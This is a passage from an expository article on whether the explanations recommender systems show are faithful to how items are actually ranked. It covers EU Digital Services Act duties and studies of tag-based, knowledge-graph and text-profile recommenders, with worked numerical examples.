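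"Not Interested" therefore affects the feed, strongly enough to outweigh the account having just watched the video, but the effect doesn't always last. When accounts began watching a topic again, it returned significantly in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in 5 after "Not Interested". A test of an edited topic list would need to run long enough to catch this, since a removed topic might come back after the user watches one video about it or only after several.

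The same method could test the claim about comments. Researchers could copy an account, comment on cooking videos from one copy but not the other, and keep everything else the same. If the first copy then received more cooking videos, the comments would have influenced the feed. But TikTok's explanations are about particular videos, and researchers still couldn't say that a comment was the reason for a particular cooking video, because even identical accounts receive mostly different videos.

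Kaplan and colleagues also caution that the effects may differ in size for real users, because the study's accounts followed one topic at a time and expressed disinterest more consistently than most people could.

### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing those parameters. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, and must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

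A decoupled reason beside a video would not satisfy this duty, because the explanation must appear in the platform's terms and software that doesn't consult the recommending model cannot establish which criteria matter most. But Article 27 doesn't require a reason for each item, so a platform could describe its ranking accurately in its terms and still show decoupled reasons in the feed.

Article 26 comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation, though only for advertising. For each advertisement, users must be able to get meaningful information about the main parameters "used to determine" who sees it and, where applicable, how to change them. A reason generated without consulting the model could meet this requirement only if it happened to name the parameters the platform had used, even if it described the user perfectly.

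Facebook's practice in 2018, before the Act existed, would be hard to defend under this wording. An explanation that cites an interest in video games but omits a rare illness leaves out the parameter that did most to determine the audience. The generic explanations from 2024 are harder to judge, because they may have been accurate about what the advertiser requested. But Article 26 does not limit the duty to the advertiser's choices, and the Act's recitals refer to explaining the logic behind an advertisement, including any profiling. If Meta's software picks the audience, the duty seems to cover the software's main criteria.

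Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has so far done little to clarify how exact a reason must be. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the platform's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

Article 37 also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and give the auditors access to relevant data. An auditor with that access could run deletion tests on the ranking system itself.

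## Recommenders that compute with the tags they show

A designer who wants a readable explanation to give the real reason for a recommendation can build a recommender that ranks items using the tags or facts it shows. If "quirky" is a term in the sum that ranks the films, "because you like quirky films" can both justify the recommendation and truthfully report why the model made it. It remains to ask how much accuracy this design loses and how much of the ranking the explanation still leaves out.

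### Predicting ratings from tag preferences

Sen and colleagues, whose formula gave Maria's liking for "quirky", also used tag preferences to recommend films. Their most accurate tag-based method fits a separate equation for each film:

rating(u, m) = h₀ + h₁ · pref(u, t₁) + … + hₙ · pref(u, tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the film's tags, and pref is the user's preference for a tag, adjusted for the averages of the tag and the user. The program learns the weights h from the film's existing ratings. Suppose the equation for *Fargo* is 3.8 + 0.5 · quirky + 0.1 · Minnesota, and Maria's adjusted preferences are 1.2 and −0.5. Her predicted rating is 3.8 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 4.35. The explanation "Because you like quirky films" correctly names the tag that added the most to her predicted rating, but most of that rating comes from the constant, 3.8, which is the same for everyone.

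The main comparison was with a form of matrix factorisation that had done well in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Users had given at least four stars to 83% of the tag method's top five recommendations, against 80% for matrix factorisation. The tag method predicted ratings slightly less accurately, with an average error of 0.584 stars against 0.555. An equal mixture of the two methods matched the better one on each measure, but half of each prediction then came from matrix factorisation's unnamed factors.

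The test was fairly easy, because the methods only had to order films the user had already rated, and a random order scored 53%. A tag explanation can also mislead even when the tags are in the formula. For websites without ratings, Sen and colleagues estimated tag preferences from behaviour such as clicks and searches. Ranking by those preferences alone scored 53%, the same as a random order. Adding a term for how many people had tagged each film raised the score to 77%, which was not significantly different from a baseline that gives everyone the same order. An explanation listing the user's favourite tags would have left out the term that accounted for nearly all of the improvement over a random order.

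### A profile in sentences

Balog and colleagues set out to measure how much accuracy a recommender loses if users can both read and correct its model of them. Their system describes a user in a few sentences about tags and ranks films from those sentences:

1. It scales the user's ratings from −1 (dislike) to +1 (like). The weight of a tag, w(t), is the average rating of the films that carry it.
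2. For a pair of tags, it calculates how far the films with both tags depart from the first tag's weight: w(a, b) = average(a, b) − w(a).
3. It scores each possible statement as coverage × significance × |w|. Coverage is the smaller of two shares, the rated films that have the tag and those that don't, so a tag found on almost everything scores low. Significance is the weight divided by its standard error, up to a maximum of 2.
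4. It picks the best statement, stops counting the films that statement covers, and picks again, up to five times.
5. It turns each choice into a sentence using words such as "especially if" or "unless", and adds a film the user has rated as an example.

Suppose a user has rated 24 science fiction films, giving −1 to the 18 that are not about space exploration and +1 to the 6 that are. The weight for science fiction is the average rating, (−18 + 6) / 24 = −0.5. Films with both tags average +1, so the pair's weight is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The resulting explanation is "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration."

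The published ranking formula uses smoothed probabilities that a film has each tag. Without the terms that are the same for every film, it reduces to

score(i) = Σ w(t) · log(1 + N / (μ · N(t))) + log(n⁺ + 1) − log(U + 1 − n⁻)

The sum runs over the profile's tags and pairs that film i carries. N is the number of films in the catalogue, N(t) the number with that tag or pair, and μ a smoothing constant. The last two terms measure popularity, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of people who liked and disliked the film and U is the number of users. (As printed, the formula rises with dislikes as well as likes, so it rewards films that many people have rated.)

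In a catalogue of 1,000 films, let 100 be science fiction and 10 of those be about space exploration, with μ = 1. Leaving popularity aside, the scores are:

| Film | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction about space exploration | −0.5 · 2.40 + 1.5 · 4.62 | 5.72 |
| Other science fiction | −0.5 · 2.40 | −1.20 |
| Neither | none | 0 |

If the user agrees with "You don't like science fiction" but rejects the exception, the system sets the pair's weight to zero. The space film's score drops from 5.72 to −1.20, which puts it below films that aren't science fiction. In the earlier example with a decoupled explanation, the user who had tired of quirky films only pushed film F further ahead.

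### What the sentences left out

To test the system, Balog and colleagues had 122 people rate films, check five sentences about themselves, and rate 20 recommendations. The table gives each recommender a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when better-liked films are nearer the top of its first five.

| Recommender | Without popularity | With popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks with the five statements it shows | 0.543 | 0.748 |
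| Ranks with all its statements but shows five | 0.663 | 0.782 |

A strong collaborative filtering method scored 0.624, and popularity alone scored 0.721. Restricting the ranking to the five visible statements lowered the score by 18% without the popularity terms and by 4% with them.

The smaller figure is less reassuring than it looks because none of the sentences in the five-statement version, which Balog and colleagues call fully transparent, mentions popularity. Popularity raised that version's score from 0.543 to 0.748. Adding a sentence such as "We also favour films that many people have rated" would easily fix the omission.

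The system did worse on a standard benchmark, where it had to choose from thousands of films instead of 100. It scored 0.228 on a similar measure, against 0.359 for the same collaborative method, even though this version of the system used popularity and all its statements. Balog and colleagues treat such scores as lower bounds, because users had not rated roughly four in five of the recommended films and the test counted those as failures. Unrated films count against every method in the comparison, so they don't explain the gap by themselves.

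Ignoring the example films, users accepted 57% of the single-tag statements and 34% of the paired ones. When the system replaced the rejected statements with the next candidates, the score rose from 0.748 to 0.751 with popularity and fell from 0.543 to 0.530 without it. Neither change was significant. Balog and colleagues conclude that the system is scrutable, which is true in the sense that a correction changes the ranking, but the experiment doesn't show that corrections improve the ranking. Many of the replacement statements were probably wrong too, since they came from the same method.

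### Tags inside matrix factorisation

Other designers have tried to keep the accuracy of matrix factorisation and attach tags to it. Donkers, Loepp and Ziegler (2016), in *Tag-Enhanced Collaborative Filtering for Increasing Transparency and Interactive Control*, rewrote the model's user and film factors in terms of tags. Users can move a slider for each tag, and the predicted rating is

rating(u, i) = (a(u) + w(u)) · Λ · a(i)

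where a(u) lists how strongly the user relates to each tag, w(u) holds the slider settings, and a(i) lists how strongly each tag applies to the film. Λ is a table of learned numbers linking every tag on the user's side to every tag on the film's side. With the 25 tags in their system, it has 625 entries.

The unnamed factors still affect the numbers in that table. Suppose it links a user's "quirky" to a film's "quirky" with a weight of 0.2 and to a film's "violent" with a weight of 0.6. If Maria moves her "quirky" slider from 0 to 1, a purely quirky film's score rises by 0.2 and a purely violent film's score rises by 0.6. The link may reflect a real pattern, since people who like quirky films may also rate violent ones highly, but Maria can't see it. The result would surprise her even though the tag she moved did cause it.

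In a study with 46 people, Donkers and colleagues found that perceived transparency averaged 3.20 out of 5 for ordinary matrix factorisation. For the tag version, it averaged 3.41 when participants began by rating films and 3.73 when they began by choosing three tags. Only the difference between 3.20 and 3.73 was significant. A further analysis found that starting with tags had an effect, but changing the algorithm had no significant direct effect. People apparently found the recommendations clearer when they had just told the system what they wanted.

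Tags can also influence the training without entering the final calculation. Seton, Sagheb Haghighi and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Explainable Matrix Factorization with Tags for Multi-Style Explanations*, add a penalty to the training error:

(γ / 2) · ‖p(u) − q(i)‖² · T(u, i)

Here p(u) and q(i) are the factor lists for the user and film, T is high when the film's tags match the user's tag preferences, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore makes p(u) and q(i) more similar when the tags match. The model then predicts ratings from p and q alone, so its predictions don't show how much a matching tag raised a film's score, if at all.

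With 10 factors, this method was as accurate as ordinary matrix factorisation (an error of 0.133 against 0.134, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1). With 50 factors, its error was 0.303, against 0.164 for ordinary factorisation. A related version, which uses tags to bring similar films together, had an error of 0.163. Seton and colleagues kept only heavily tagged films and active taggers, which left 2.5% of the original ratings. Even so, only one of the three recommended films in each of two sample lists had a tag explanation.

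Another approach is to make the factors themselves readable. The recommender in *From latent factors to language* treats each user as a mixture of user types, and each type has a rating for every film. If a user is 70% type A and 30% type B, and a film's rating is 5 stars for type A and 2 for type B, the prediction is 0.7 · 5 + 0.3 · 2 = 4.1. The sum is easy to follow, but someone still has to describe type A in words. *Towards Explainable Collaborative Filtering with Taste Clusters Learning* (2023) attaches tags to the clusters it uses to make recommendations. In both designs, the description of a type or cluster can be inaccurate even if the arithmetic is open.

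### Recommending by following a path

Recommenders can compute with facts as well as tags, as the knowledge-graph recommender did when it reached *Dark Water* through *Interstellar*. Another path might run from a user to *The Prestige*, which they watched, then to its director, Christopher Nolan, and then to *Memento*. A template turns this path into "*Memento* is recommended because you watched *The Prestige*, also directed by Christopher Nolan."

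The Nolan path helped the system find *Memento* as a candidate, but it may not be why *Memento* came first. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with two separate scores. The system ranks films by a relevance score, calculated from lists of numbers learned for the user and the film. For each film, it then shows the path that its search was most likely to follow. The relevance score decides whether *Memento* ranks above the other candidates.

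Several paths often lead to the same film, and the most probable one may make a poor explanation. Many such systems mostly produce reasons like "another user who watched this film liked that one", which tell the viewer little. In a questionnaire by Balloccu and colleagues, 64.6% of participants preferred a reason that mentioned something they had used recently, and 70% wanted varied types of reason across a list. Opinion was more divided on how well known the linking person or thing should be, with 40% preferring a popular one and 24.3% an obscure one.

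A designer could act on these preferences by choosing the most readable path after the ranking is final. The sentence would remain true of the film and the user, but the chosen path might have played little part in finding the film. Balloccu and colleagues instead let the quality of the path affect the ranking. In simplified form, their method scores each film as

(1 − α) · relevance + α · path quality

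Suppose α is 0.2. Film X has a relevance of 0.80 and a path quality of 0.2, and film Y has 0.75 and 0.9. X scores 0.68 and Y scores 0.78, so Y ranks higher because it has a better explanation. Its path is now part of the real reason it is recommended, but the viewer wouldn't learn from the sentence on the screen that the system had favoured films it could explain well.

Filtering paths raises the same problem. *PAGSL* (2026), a system that recommends scholars to follow, removes paths through very well-connected people because these paths lead to general fields such as "Statistics", and keeps paths through more informative fields such as "Internet of Things". If the general paths contributed to the recommendation, removing them makes the explanation more useful but less complete.

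*Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) proposes checks on the weights that a system gives to its paths. Researchers can train the model several times to see whether the weights stay similar, or add an irrelevant path to see whether it gets a low weight. *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning* (2021) instead measures faithfulness by whether the paths agree with the user's past behaviour, but a path could pass that test without affecting the ranking.

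### Films without good tags

A recommender that ranks by tags may never show a film that has none, whereas a decoupled system can still recommend it without a tag explanation. Balog and colleagues began with 27,278 films and kept 5,839 after removing poor tags and films with too few good ones. The remaining films accounted for 89% of the ratings, so the filtering mostly removed obscure films, which people most need help finding. Knowledge graphs have a similar weakness. According to *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), they are expensive to build and of limited use where structured facts are scarce.

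Bad tags also do more damage in these recommenders, because they distort the ranking as well as the explanation. In Balog and colleagues' study, participants did not accept the example film as an illustration of the preference for 27% of the single-tag statements, although they had rated the film and it carried the tag. Some may have changed their minds about the film, but others probably thought the tag didn't fit.

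Even an accurate tag explanation would omit later filters, such as the lapsed licence that kept film H off the screen in the earlier example.

### Profiles that users can edit in plain language

Newer systems replace the list of tags with a written profile, such as "enjoys slow crime dramas and dislikes musicals", and give it to a language model that scores the items. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies found these systems about as accurate as existing recommenders and sometimes better. *SciNUP* (2025) notes that text-based recommendations have been competitive with item-based collaborative filtering, particularly when the system has little history about a user.

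In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) give a strong reason to examine those comparisons closely. They rebuilt a 2024 system that summarises a person's reviews as a profile and predicts ratings from it. On Amazon films, the system scored 0.945 for ranking quality, almost the same as matrix factorisation at 0.948. But as in Sen and colleagues' test, it only had to order items the person had already chosen.

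They then asked it to pick out one film a person had liked from among 99 the person had never interacted with. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation trained to rank | 0.806 |
| Popularity | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profile and film titles | 0.542 |
| Text profile, titles and descriptions | 0.510 |

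Editing the profile had little useful effect. When Mamie and van den Bergh changed the stated taste from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, predicted ratings rose by similar amounts for romance, action and crime films, and the share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The model used the text mainly as a sign of how generously the person rates films in general, so a user could correct the whole profile and still get almost the same list.

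Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training method rather than the written profile. The system learned only from films people had chosen to review, so it had no examples of a poor match between a person and a film. Matrix factorisation trained on ratings scored similarly, which supports their explanation. Training a text-profile system to rank films, including unsuitable ones, might close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

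Researchers can also look for readable concepts inside an existing recommender. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) found internal features that correspond to genres, popularity and trends over time. Extracting these features does not affect the recommender's accuracy, and an explanation based on them would not be decoupled from the model, because they come from its internal numbers. So far, changing the features has changed the recommendations only slightly.

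*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's editable topic list, which Meta introduced while keeping its existing ranking models. Users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. The system uses each interest as a search query for new videos, and it can raise matching videos in the ranking or reserve places for them near the top. In a randomised experiment, removing all of these mechanisms reduced the share of newly added interests that received a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points.

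An added topic therefore does help to select videos, which answers part of the question that outside auditors could not settle. But a separate program also labels videos that the ordinary recommender found by itself, so a video about painting can count towards an interest in painting that had nothing to do with its selection. "Because you're interested in painting" would be accurate for a video in a reserved place and decoupled for one that the system only labelled afterwards. Guo and colleagues record where each video came from separately from which interest it matches, so Meta could tell the two cases apart.

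Their figures don't show whether the interests make recommendations more accurate. People who had added an interest liked 11.55% of matching videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and watched them for 10% less time.
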